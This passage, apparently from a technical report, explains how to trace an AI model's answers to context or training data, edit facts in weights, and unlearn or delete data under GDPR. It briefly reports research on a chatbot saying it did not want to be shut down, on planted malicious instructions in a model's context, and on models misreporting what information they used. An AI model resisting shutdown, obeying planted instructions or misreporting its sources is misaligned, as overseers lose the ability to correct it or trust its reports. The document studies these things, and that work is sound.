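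Even the best method reduced the model's general performance. After the researchers used varied examples to write twenty facts into its weights, its score on a small general benchmark had fallen from 81.0 to 62.3 percent. When they put each fact back in the prompt, this weakened model answered 77 percent of the harder questions about it, compared with about 46 percent from its weights alone. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), which used a different method, found similar damage. After four updates, recall of the first task had fallen to 31 percent of its original level, and the model's capacity for new learning was shrinking at a rate that would eliminate 90 percent of it within twelve updates.

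The facts that O'Neill and colleagues' model could no longer use had left traces. Among facts taught by repetition, counting each fact once per run across three runs, there were 54 cases in which the model failed every question at the end. Yet the original statement typically kept 69 percent of the log-probability it had gained when the model first learned it. Of the 327 wrong answers, 225 contained material from a later fact, which suggests that newer facts interfered with older ones that were still partly present, although the researchers didn't show that the older facts could be recovered. A company therefore can't assume that information has left the weights just because the model has stopped repeating it.

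## Tracing an answer to its source

Suppose an assistant tells an employee that a meeting is on Friday when it is really on Thursday. To fix the mistake, someone has to find out whether "Friday" came from the model's context or its training, and then which document or training example was responsible. They can test a passage in the context by deleting it and running the model again, which takes little compute, but testing a training example the same way means retraining the model without it.

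### Removing a passage and running the model again

If a passage caused an answer, the model should be less likely to give that answer without it. Testing a hundred passages one at a time takes a hundred runs, and can miss passages that matter only together. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, need fewer runs because they remove many passages at once. Their method splits the context into sentences and makes random versions in which each sentence has a 50 percent chance of staying. For each version, the model calculates the probability p of its original answer. The method then fits a linear formula to the results:

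log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it isn't, and the fitted number wᵢ is the sentence's score. Suppose "Thursday" has a probability of 95 percent when the sentence about the meeting is present and 10 percent otherwise. The left side is then 2.94 or −2.20, so that sentence scores about 5.1 and the others score about zero.

An answer usually depends on only a few sentences, so the fitting procedure favours formulas in which most scores are exactly zero. This keeps the number of runs low, and in one example 32 were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

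Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two sets of questions and a set of news summaries. With 32 runs, it matched or beat every alternative they tried, including removing sentences one at a time. They also planted malicious instructions in the context, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 85 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the model and the type of attack.

Tracing an answer with the 32 runs takes about 32 times as much computation as producing it, but the operator can do it afterwards, and only for answers that someone questions. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) seeks guarantees on how few runs are enough to approximate the effect of removing each passage.

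The method can fail when several passages contain the same information. If two emails both report the move to Thursday, removing either one changes nothing, and a linear formula can't represent that the answer needs at least one of them. The method can also miss indirect sources. A model might write "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." It can work out the age from the first sentence, so removing the passage with the birth date may hardly affect the second. This problem matters for agents because they build on their own earlier messages. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces an answer back through those messages one step at a time, which raised the share of true sources found from 41.6 to 85.7 percent with one model.

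### Attention scores and citations

Using attention scores to trace an answer takes little extra computation, because the model has already calculated each token's share of attention. But a large share doesn't show that the answer would have changed without the token, since later layers may make little use of the information attention passed on. In the ContextCite tests, average attention did nearly as well as ContextCite with Llama-3-8B but quite poorly with Phi-3-mini.

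*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) found that some attention heads are much more useful than others for tracing an answer to its source. When a model answered a question about field goals in a football game, one head gave high scores to the distances mentioned in the answer, while two others focused on seemingly unrelated words. The researchers removed random pieces of text to learn how much weight to give each head's scores. The weighted scores were then about as accurate as removal tests and took several times less computation. Attention can therefore predict the result of a removal test, but only after researchers have run enough of these tests to calibrate it.

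A model's own citations can show that a passage supports an answer, but not that the model used the passage to produce it. The model may have answered from its weights and then cited a passage that happened to agree. A passage can also cause an answer that nothing in the context supports, if the model misread it.

### Two histories for the same weights

In the example of the two meetings, training on the budget meeting and then the staff meeting left the weights at (4.92, 2.56). A single update could have produced the same numbers. The length of this vector is √(4.92² + 2.56²) = 5.546, and dividing by the length gives a key of (0.887, 0.462). If the layer starts at (0, 0) and trains once on this key with the value 5.546, its error is 5.546 and its weights become

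5.546 × (0.887, 0.462) = (4.92, 2.56)

Someone who has only the weights can't tell whether the layer learned about two real meetings or a single invented one. Asking it questions won't help, because both histories produce the same weights and therefore the same answers. With a real model, an investigator may be able to guess well, for instance if the model recites a document word for word, but the weights still contain no record of the updates that produced them.

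A log of the updates would distinguish the two histories. Like the dual form, it would show that the layer's wrong answer for the budget meeting is 4.92 because the first update contributed 3 and the second contributed 1.92.

This split doesn't show what would have happened without one of the meetings. If the layer had never trained on the budget meeting, the error for the staff meeting would have been 5 instead of 3.2, and the weights would have ended at (3, 4). The answer for the budget meeting would then have been 3, so removing that meeting lowers the answer by 1.92, not by the 3 recorded in the log. Removing the staff meeting also lowers it by 1.92, but removing both lowers it by the full 4.92. Finding the effect of one example therefore requires rerunning the later updates without it, or estimating what they would have been, rather than just crossing out its entry in the log.

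### Influence functions

Influence functions are a way to make that estimate without retraining. They come from 1970s statistics, and researchers brought them to deep learning in 2017. They address the question of how a model's weights, and hence its outputs, would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. For an example z and an output f, such as the log-probability of "Thursday", the influence is

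I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The vector ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss on the example at the trained weights θ, and ∇f(θ) is the direction in which the output rises fastest. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It measures how steeply that loss rises as the weights move away from θ in each direction, and its inverse shrinks changes that would sharply raise the loss on the other data. With N training examples, adding another copy of z should change the output by about I(z)/N, and removing z should change it by about −I(z)/N.

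The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 52 billion weights it would contain about 2.7 × 10²¹ numbers. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, 2023) made the calculation feasible at that size by treating each layer separately and building its part of the Hessian from much smaller matrices.

They used it to study why a chatbot might say it didn't want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the chatbot's reply but had little to do with its meaning. For a model with 52 billion weights, the most influential text was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which a computer named Hal wants its human crew to stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. Larger models generally drew on texts that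 resembled their replies in more abstract ways. Influence was spread over many texts, which suggests that typical answers don't come from memorising a few of them.

Grosse and colleagues also found that a text had little influence unless phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. When they reversed the order, the influence fell almost to zero, much as one would expect from the reversal curse.

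These results are useful for forming hypotheses, but they don't establish which texts caused an answer. The formula assumes that training has reached a unique best set of weights, which doesn't happen with large models. Grosse and colleagues used a version that instead estimates how an example would affect a model kept close to its present weights and outputs. They checked their estimates against that quantity, not against the results of retraining, and could search only a fraction of the training data. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions did poorly on most of the tasks they tested. They blame the approximations and the uncertain end point of fine-tuning, and argue more fundamentally that a change in weights needn't produce a corresponding change in behaviour.

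### Checking predictions against retraining

The standard test of these methods is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers retrain the model many times, leaving out a random subset of the training data each time, and then measure how well the method predicted the ranking of the results. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) came close to a perfect score by differentiating through the entire training run. The method works backwards from the last update to the first, reloading the weights and data used at each step, and calculates how the final output depends on the importance given to each example.

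The two meetings show what this calculation can and can't predict. If c₁ and c₂ multiply the updates for the budget and staff meetings, the final answer for the budget meeting is

3c₁ + 3c₂ − 1.08c₁c₂

With both set to 1, this is 4.92, and the slope for either meeting is 3 − 1.08 = 1.92. The method therefore correctly predicts that removing one meeting lowers the answer by 1.92. It predicts that removing both lowers the answer by 3.84, the sum of the two slopes, but the true fall is 4.92. Ilyas and Engstrom's predictions also got worse as they removed more data.

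| Method and training run | Score against retraining |
|---|---|
| MAGIC, image classifier, 1% of data removed | 0.96 |
| Best earlier method, same classifier | 0.25 |
| MAGIC, LoRA fine-tuning of a model with two billion weights, 1% removed | 0.97 |
| MAGIC, 100-step stretches of training, 152 million weights | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| MAGIC, full training run from scratch, 86 million weights | 0.17 to 0.22 |

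The last two rows come from *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026), a study of small language models trained on web text and arithmetic. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the numbers in the calculation grew so large that 44.7 percent of the scores overflowed. Limiting this growth produced usable scores, but they predicted the results of retraining little better than chance. The method worked well on short stretches of training that began from a saved checkpoint.

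This is fairly encouraging for weight memory, since a company could save a checkpoint before each small update and trace what the model learned from that update. It is much less encouraging for tracing an answer through a year of updates.

Lee and colleagues also found that the ranking of individual pieces of training data hardly carried over to other runs. When they changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the correlation between the old and new rankings was at most 0.09. The same thing happens in the example of the two meetings. If the staff meeting comes first, the weights end at (3, 4), and removing either meeting leaves the budget answer at 3. Each meeting's effect changes from 1.92 to zero, although the data are the same. Patterns for whole categories of data were more stable. Worked examples, for instance, were consistently overrepresented among both the most helpful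 and the most harmful pieces.

Randomness also makes the methods hard to evaluate. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) compared how much a model's outputs vary between random seeds and between subsets of the data. For an image classifier, the variance from seeds was 3.43 times the variance from data. By their formula, even a perfect prediction of the average effect would have a correlation of only 0.48 with single retraining runs, or 0.77 with averages of five runs. The problem was smaller for two language models, with ratios of 0.19 and 0.39. Ilyas and Engstrom avoid it by fixing the seeds and the order of the data, so their method explains one particular model, not what the same data would produce on average.

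Retraining takes a lot of compute, so the evidence comes mostly from small models and few examples. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), for instance, reports full retraining tests for only four text samples.

Tracing is also expensive. Tracing one answer with MAGIC costs three to five times as much as the training run. If training an adapter costs $500, tracing one answer would cost $1,500 to $2,500, while ContextCite could trace an answer that cost five cents to generate to its context for about $1.60. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the cost of tracing many answers. A single backward pass can measure a weighted combination of answers, so they estimate the individual effects from a small number of well-chosen combinations. This method beat the alternatives they tried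 on a language model with 92 million weights.

Adding up separate scores can still miss joint effects. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives the example of an ability that needs at least one of data groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. Removing any one group leaves the ability intact, but removing both groups in either pair destroys it.

### Matching text without showing cause

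A much faster approach is to search the training data for the words in the answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the OLMo models, whose training data are public. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer. The search is fast because the researchers sorted every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so software can look up a phrase the way a person looks up a word in a dictionary. The system keeps the longest and most unusual matches and displays the documents that contain them.

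When an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, OLMoTrace found the same words in its training data. A user could then open a matching document and judge whether to trust it. This helps with checking facts, but a match doesn't show that the model learned the fact from that document. Many other documents may contain the same fact in different words, and the model might have given the same answer without training on the one the user opened. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matches as causes of the answer or as evidence that it is true.

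Exact matching can also miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in a piece of code leaves only short matching fragments, which many programs share, so the original no longer ranks first. A one-word answer such as "Thursday" gives the search almost no text to match.

### When context and weights hold the same fact

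The easiest way to tell whether an answer came from context or weights is to ask about a fact on which the two differ. Suppose a model's weights store Thursday as the day of a meeting, but a document in its context lists Friday. If the model answers "Friday", the answer almost certainly came from the document.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, found that a model's agreement with a suggested answer is much weaker evidence that it used the suggestion when the suggestion is correct. They gave models questions along with a user's suggested answer, then asked again four times without it. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model adopted it but gave the same answer at most once in the four repeats. Models rarely gave a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion had influenced them. When the suggestion was right, checking whether the answer matched it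 was nearly useless for detecting influence in the Qwen models, because they could often answer correctly without it.

Conflict tests show which source a model follows when its context and weights disagree, but not which it uses when they agree. When they agree, removing the document doesn't change the answer, so ContextCite gives the document a low score even though it supports the answer. The score correctly predicts the effect of removing the document, but a user could easily take it to mean that the document was irrelevant.

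In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested whether such scores can separate the two sources. They fine-tuned models on cybersecurity texts, then gave them contexts containing three passages from those texts and three that weren't in the fine-tuning data. They adapted four attribution methods, including ContextCite, to label each passage by its source. The best method was right 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Fine-tuning also considerably changed which passages the methods ranked highest.

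Part of this failure comes from how the test defines a correct label. It counts a passage as weight knowledge if it was in the fine-tuning data, even though the model may have read it from the context. Still, the results show that an operator can't use these scores to tell whether a model had already learned what a passage says.

A classifier trained on a model's internal state may do better. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) found that when either the context or the weights would have been enough to produce the answer, their classifiers attributed it to context in 87.1 percent of cases. When a known fact was paired with an unrelated passage, the classifiers attributed 92 percent of answers to the weights, so they weren't merely detecting that a passage was present. However, the classifiers did worse when the unrelated passage contained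 the exact words of the answer. The 87.1 percent also can't be independently confirmed, because removing either source would leave the answer unchanged.

If the weight memory is an adapter, the operator can at least test each source separately by running the model with and without the adapter, and with and without the document:

| | Document in context | No document |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter attached | Thursday | Thursday |
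| Adapter detached | Thursday | Doesn't know |

These results mean that either source alone would have been enough to produce the answer. Anyone correcting the date would have to change both, and knowing this is often more useful than knowing which one the model used.

Asking the model what it relied on takes even less work, but current models are bad at answering. Zhou and colleagues told eleven frontier models to end each answer with a line naming the information they had used. When a suggestion had changed the answer, nine of the models named it only 1 to 31 percent of the time. GPT-5 mini named it 71 percent of the time, but also named 65 percent of the suggestions that had made no difference. Averaging accuracy over the two kinds of case gave each of the eleven models a score between 0.50 and 0.66, where 0.50 is chance.

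Zhou and colleagues corrected the final line of four open models' own answers using the results of removal tests, then fine-tuned the models on the corrected answers, which raised their scores to between 0.85 and 0.90. A model trained to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning scored 0.74 there but only 0.50 in the answer that users see. Training on user suggestions alone made the models worse at crediting other kinds of information, so a company would need to train on every kind that its model uses.

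### What an update log must hold

To trace an answer through the weights, an operator needs enough information to repeat the training exactly and then repeat it with something left out. The two meetings show why a list of training documents isn't enough:

| What the log must record | A change in the example | Final weights, instead of (4.92, 2.56) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The budget meeting is on the 4th, not the 3rd | (5.56, 2.08) |
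| Order | The staff meeting comes first | (3, 4) |
| Starting checkpoint | Training starts from (0, 1), not (0, 0) | (4.44, 2.92) |
| Settings | The learning rate is 0.5, not 1 | (2.73, 1.64) |
| Random seeds | A different seed puts the staff meeting first | (3, 4) |

In a real model, the starting checkpoint has to include the optimiser's state, which often contains running averages of past gradients. The settings include the choice of optimiser, and Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that assuming the wrong one was the largest setup error in such calculations. Seeds can determine an adapter's initial values as well as the order of the data. The log should also identify the software and hardware, because small differences in rounding can build up over many steps.

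Recording the data is hard because the best methods of writing facts into weights train on model-generated text. One email about a meeting might become 24 questions, answers and rewordings. The log has to link each of these to the email and to the model that generated the text, or a trace will stop before it reaches the email. With reinforcement learning, the log must also keep the model's sampled answers and their rewards, since another run would produce different ones.

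Software can recompute the weights from the starting checkpoint and the log, so the operator doesn't have to save them after every step. Regular checkpoints are still worth keeping, because Lee and colleagues' method worked only on short stretches of training. The same records can also help the operator remove data and oversee the model.

Replaying a log can also expose missing entries. If the entry for the budget meeting is gone, the replay ends at (3, 4) instead of the actual weights, (4.92, 2.56). But a match doesn't prove that the log is true, since a false log with the single invented value 5.546 also produces the actual weights. Forging a history for billions of weights would presumably be much harder. Even so, the operator should write each entry at the time of the update and store it where nobody can alter it.

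## Correcting and deleting what a model has learned

Suppose the staff meeting in the earlier example moves from the 5th to the 6th, and the company also wants the budget meeting removed from its assistant's memory. Once someone finds both facts in a text file, they can correct one and delete the other in a minute. Correcting a fact in weights is possible but often unreliable, and truly deleting one usually requires repeating some of the training.

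### Changing the text and everything made from it

Correcting or deleting an entry in a text memory takes effect in the next conversation that loads the file. But anything that software made from the old version remains, such as a summary of last month's conversations that mentions a budget meeting that was deleted from the file.

The deleted fact can also come back. If a background process rereads old conversations to refresh the notes, it may find the budget meeting and write it down again, so the person has to remove the original conversation as well. If the notes are stored in git, the deleted line also stays in the history until someone rewrites that history.

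Deleting a sentence from a saved KV cache is harder than deleting it from a file, because attention has already passed information from the sentence to later tokens. From the second layer on, the keys and values of those tokens may contain traces of it, so the server has to remove the sentence's own keys and values and recompute the cache from that point. If the sentence ended at token 1,000 of a 128,000-token document, the server has to process 127,000 tokens again. The result is exactly the cache that the shorter document would have produced.

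All this takes careful record-keeping, but an operator who finds every copy and everything derived from it can delete the fact completely.

### Editing one fact in the weights

Knowledge editing is meant to make a similarly small change to weights. The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually spoiled the answer, and then restored the model's original internal vectors one at a time to see which ones brought "Seattle" back.

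On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. The feed-forward networks in the middle layers mattered most for recovering that probability, at the last token of the subject's name. Restoring a feed-forward network's output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

ROME treats the second matrix in one of these networks as a memory that returns a value for each key, like the two-weight layer. The key k\* is the matrix's input at the last token of the subject's name, averaged over several texts that end with the name. To find the value v\*, gradient descent searches for an output vector that would make the model answer "Paris" instead of "Seattle", with a penalty for changing what kind of thing the model takes the Space Needle to be. The weights stay fixed during this search. ROME then changes the matrix in one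 step:

W ← W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Like a gradient update for one example, this edit adds a rank-one matrix, formed by multiplying an error by a row vector. The edit differs in using the inverse of C, a matrix that records the directions the keys of other facts use, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying by the inverse turns the edit away from the directions those keys use most.

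In the example, the weights are (4.92, 2.56) and the staff meeting's key k\* is (0.6, 0.8). C is the sum of kkᵀ over the two meetings' keys, so C⁻¹k\* is (0, 1.25). The error and the denominator are both 1, so the update adds (0, 1.25) to the weights, making them (4.92, 3.81). The layer now returns 6 for the staff meeting and still returns 4.92 for the budget meeting. An ordinary gradient step made the same correction but raised the budget answer to 5.52.

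The edit is this clean only because there are two keys and two weights. If a third meeting had the key (0, 1) and C didn't include that key, the edit would raise that meeting's answer from 2.56 to 3.81. A real matrix stores far more facts than it has independent directions, so an edit can reduce interference but not eliminate it.

On a standard set of 10,000 questions, ROME produced the requested answer 99.8 percent of the time, compared with 22.2 percent before editing.

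### Related facts that stay the same

An edit made through the key for "the staff meeting" changes what the model retrieves when a prompt mentions the staff meeting. A question about what happens on the 5th uses a different key, so the model may still answer "the staff meeting". Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their edits work in one direction and change one fact at a time.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced a benchmark that tests whether editing one fact also changes the other facts that should change with it. In the staff meeting example, one of these is the deadline for the agenda. Prominent editing methods often failed to make such changes consistently in the paper's tests. Text memories have the same problem, but a person can search them for every note that mentions the meeting.

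An edited model can return to the old fact within a single answer. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) gives an example in which a model stated the new fact, retracted it, and finished the answer using the old one. The original knowledge was evidently still somewhere in its weights. A changed answer is therefore poor evidence that an edit has removed the earlier information, which matters if the edit was meant to delete it.

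### Success rates under realistic testing

Until 2025, many studies reported that editing worked almost perfectly. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested it by using six methods to correct questions that models had actually answered wrongly. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the edited model gave the right answer only 38.5 percent of the time on average, although earlier tests had put success at around 96 percent. Their results for Llama-3-8b show how far the scores fell:

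| Editing method | One edit, usual test | One edit, realistic test | 1,000 edits in a row, realistic test | Unrelated answers preserved after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M (fine-tuning) | 100% | 56.0% | 22.9% | 0.4% |
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 0% | 0% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 100% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% | 7.2% | 10.4% |

(MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once. GRACE and WISE store edits in added parts of the network.)

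The usual test of an edit was too easy. It used exactly the same wording as the edit, supplied the correct earlier tokens while the model answered, cut the answer off at the length of the correct one, and gave credit for partial matches. The cut-off hid many errors. With realistic prompts, ROME's success rate fell from 78.3 to 55.6 percent when answers ran until the model ended them. One edited model correctly answered "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day, then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd".

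Some of the shortfall in success therefore occurs because the model keeps generating text when it should stop, and it may still have learned the new fact. That distinction matters little to someone who receives the whole answer.

The damage from repeated edits is more serious. Across three models and all the methods, average success after 1,000 edits was about 9 percent. In another test, Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to make 100 edits in five groups of 20 and rechecked the earlier groups after each new one. Success on the first group started high but fell sharply, and later edits were less effective even right after they were made. GRACE preserved unrelated answers perfectly but rarely produced the edited fact.

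### Better editors in 2026

Part of the problem with repeated edits has a mathematical solution. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, compared making edits one after another with making them all in a single batch. On Llama-3-8B, MEMIT and a later method called AlphaEdit both broke down after about 2,000 edits in sequence, but batch editing still worked after 10,000. Batch editing has one set of weights to find, W₀ + Δ, which fits all the new facts while changing the model's outputs for old keys as little as possible. With W₀ as the original weights, the solution is

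Δ = BA⁻¹, where A = λ₁Σᵢkᵢkᵢᵀ + λ₂K₀K₀ᵀ and B = λ₁Σᵢrᵢkᵢᵀ

Here rᵢ is the original weights' error on edit i, the columns of K₀ are the old keys, and the two λs set the balance between learning and preserving. Because A and B are both sums, the software can add a new fact's terms to them and get the same weights as if it had edited all the facts in one batch. The order of the edits therefore doesn't affect the result, apart from rounding errors.

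Liu and colleagues also compared the upper limits on how much the weights can change. The limit grows in proportion to the number of edits if each edit ignores earlier ones, and logarithmically if each edit takes earlier ones into account. With the batch-equivalent method, the limit doesn't grow.

This removes the penalty for editing in sequence, but the result can be no better than batch editing. In Yang and colleagues' realistic test, MEMIT's success rate stayed below 30 percent even when it made all 1,000 edits in one batch. The 10,000-edit comparison also used the CounterFact benchmark, where Yang and colleagues found that realistic testing lowered average success for single edits from 96.5 to 55.7 percent.

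Other new editing methods still have trouble with far fewer facts. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tested RoSE, a method for making several edits about the same subject. On Qwen2.5-7B, RoSE outperformed rival methods with up to 40 edits in a row, scoring 64.9 percent overall. On Llama-3.1-8B, it led with up to 20 edits, scoring 67.3 percent, but its score fell to 59.2 percent at 40. Shi's added loss term probably still has the strongest result on facts that depend on an edited fact.

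In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about weight editing in general. They varied the complexity of the facts and the number of edits, and found that weight edits consistently damaged models' core abilities. A simple retrieval system did better than every weight-editing method in all the conditions they tested.

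Ren and colleagues explain the damage by pointing out that a model's internal vectors vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest direction has about 128 million times the scale of the weakest. A small edit along a weak direction is therefore enormous compared with the signal normally there. They don't assume that weak directions carry meaning or that editing methods target them, so they identify a vulnerability but don't prove that it causes all the damage.

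Some later work on editing has returned to supplying new facts as text. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) describes LightEdit, which retrieves the new fact, adds it to the question, and lowers the probability of the model's old answer as the model generates its response. On three benchmarks, LightEdit outperformed existing methods for making long series of edits.

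### Why subtracting an update is not deletion

Even if the operator has kept a log of updates, subtracting the budget meeting's update doesn't produce the weights the layer would have had without it. That update, the first, added (3, 0), and subtracting this from (4.92, 2.56) leaves (1.92, 2.56). If the layer had never trained on the budget meeting, its weights would be (3, 4).

The results differ because the second update added only the part of the staff meeting's date that the first had not supplied. When the operator deletes the other date by subtracting the first update, the layer returns 3.2 for the staff meeting instead of 5.

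The subtraction also leaves evidence of the deleted date. Someone who knows the two keys and that the staff meeting is on the 5th can see that the answer is 1.8 too low. They can then divide 1.8 by 0.6, the dot product of the keys, to get 3, the date of the budget meeting.

Subtraction would have worked if the layer had added value × key for each meeting without correcting for the error. Its weights would then be (6, 4), and subtracting (3, 0) would leave exactly (3, 4). But a layer with weights (6, 4) returns 6 and 6.8 for the two meetings, so it is much less accurate while it stores both. Correcting for errors makes the memory more accurate, but it also makes each update depend on the facts stored before it.

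The same thing happens in a language model, because each gradient depends on the weights that earlier updates produced. An operator can cleanly subtract the latest update, or detach an adapter, as long as no later training has built on it. After further training, correcting the weights in the example would take a change of (−1.92, 1.44), which does not appear in the log.

### Approximate unlearning

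The goal of unlearning is a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Retraining without that data would achieve this, but it takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for approximations. A common method is to run gradient ascent on the data to be forgotten, which makes the model worse at predicting it. Ordinary training continues on other data to protect the rest of the model's knowledge. Other methods train the model to give a different answer or scramble its internal vectors when the unwanted subject comes up. Influence functions can also estimate what the weights would have been without a given training example, with the errors described in the previous section.

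With the two meetings, such a method can appear to succeed. Starting from weights of (4.92, 2.56), one step of gradient ascent on the budget meeting gives (6.84, 2.56), and one step of ordinary training on the staff meeting then gives (6.15, 1.64). The layer now returns the correct 5 for the staff meeting and 6.15 for the budget meeting, so it seems to have forgotten only the budget meeting. But its weights are now 3.9 away from (3, 4), up from 2.4 before the two steps.

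The weights (3, 4) were never trained on the budget meeting, but they return 3 for it because its key resembles the staff meeting's. A test that only checked whether the layer still gave the old answer would accept the wrong weights and reject the right ones. The match here is a coincidence of the numbers, but a real model can also infer a fact that was not in its training data. A fair test compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the data, but few people can afford to retrain a large model.

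Researchers have also repeatedly recovered knowledge that seemed to be gone with a small amount of further training, sometimes on text that didn't contain the removed facts. Rewording the question can be enough to recover it, and so can storing the weights at lower precision to save memory. These results suggest that many methods make knowledge harder to reach without removing it. They fit O'Neill and colleagues' finding that facts a model could no longer use had left traces in its probabilities.

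This is a particular problem for continual learning. Weekly updates are the kind of further training that has revived supposedly removed knowledge, so the operator would have to repeat the tests after each one. Approximate unlearning may still be worthwhile for making a mistake or an unwanted answer rarer, but it gives the operator little basis for promising that the data are gone.

### Removing data exactly

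Exact methods make sure that no remaining weight depends on the deleted data. Suppose a company trains a memory on ten batches of documents at $50 a batch and then has to remove one document:

| Method | Cost of removing the document | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on everything else | About $500 | Time, and the use of the old model |
| Ten shards with a separate model each | About $50 | Links between documents in different shards |
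| Return to a checkpoint and replay the rest | $50 to $500, or $275 on average | Storage for checkpoints and a full log |
| One adapter per source | Nothing for a whole source, or about $50 for one document in it | Links between sources |

Sharding means dividing the data into parts, training a separate model or adapter on each, and combining their outputs to answer a question. Deleting an item then requires retraining only one of them. The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. Ten deletions spread at random over ten shards affect 6.5 of them on average, so handling the requests together would cost about $325. Answering a question may also require running all ten models, and none of them can combine premises from different shards, because each was trained on only one.

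Returning to a checkpoint saved before the model trained on a document removes the document's influence exactly, if the operator can repeat the rest of the later training from the log. In the example, the operator goes back to (0, 0), trains on the staff meeting alone and gets (3, 4). Removing an older document this way takes more compute because there is more training to repeat. The operator also has to delete every later checkpoint from the original training, since those still depend on the document.

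Replay needs particular care when models write their own training data. If a model learned about the budget meeting from a document in January and wrote practice questions in March, some of the questions may mention the meeting or reflect what the model learned about it. The operator has to leave out the January document and also generate the March questions again with a model that wasn't trained on it, which makes the replay slower and changes the result.

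Liu and colleagues' editing method combines edits in two sums, A and B, so it should also be possible to remove individual edits. The software would subtract an edit's terms from A and B and recalculate the weights. The result would be the same as if only the remaining edits had been made, provided that their keys and values were calculated from the original model. Removing edits this way would not delete facts learned in pretraining.

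Adapters are the simplest to delete, because the operator can stop loading one and erase the file. But adapters trained separately can interfere with each other when combined, as in the example of the two meetings. An adapter trained only on the budget meeting holds (3, 0), and one trained only on the staff meeting holds (3, 4). Detaching the first leaves exactly the right weights, but attaching both adds up to (6, 4), which gets both dates wrong. A system with many adapters therefore needs a reliable way to choose between them.

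FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, is a mixture of experts, a model with several alternative feed-forward networks and a router that picks some of them for each token. Each data owner trains an expert on its own documents, alongside a frozen copy of the same public expert. Using the same frozen expert helps the separately trained experts work together later. The router has a separate vector for each expert, so the operator can remove an expert and its vector without further training.

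The largest version has 37 billion weights, of which 20 billion are active for each token. Adding the owners' experts gave an average relative improvement of 41 percent over the public model across 31 tasks, so a model with removable parts can still be useful. The design suits a publisher or a hospital that may withdraw its whole collection. But each expert contains billions of weights, so using one to make a single person's email deletable would take a great deal of computation. Any fact that also appears in the public data or in another owner's documents remains after an expert is removed.

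### The right to erasure

European law gives people grounds to ask for such deletions. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can have personal data erased in several situations, including when the organisation no longer needs the data, processed them unlawfully, or relied on consent the person has since withdrawn. Exceptions apply, for example to protect freedom of expression or to meet legal obligations. People can also have inaccurate data corrected. The organisation must act without undue delay and normally report what it has done within a month, or within three months for complex requests.

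These rights plainly cover a note about an employee, but they cover a model's weights only if the weights contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, that a trained model is not always anonymous. It asked regulators to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data from it directly or obtain them by asking it questions, taking into account all the means people are reasonably likely to use.

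According to the opinion, a model designed to provide information about the people in its training data can't meet that standard. That description probably fits much of weight memory. For example, an adapter that has learned which colleague handles which problem is useful because it answers questions about named people.

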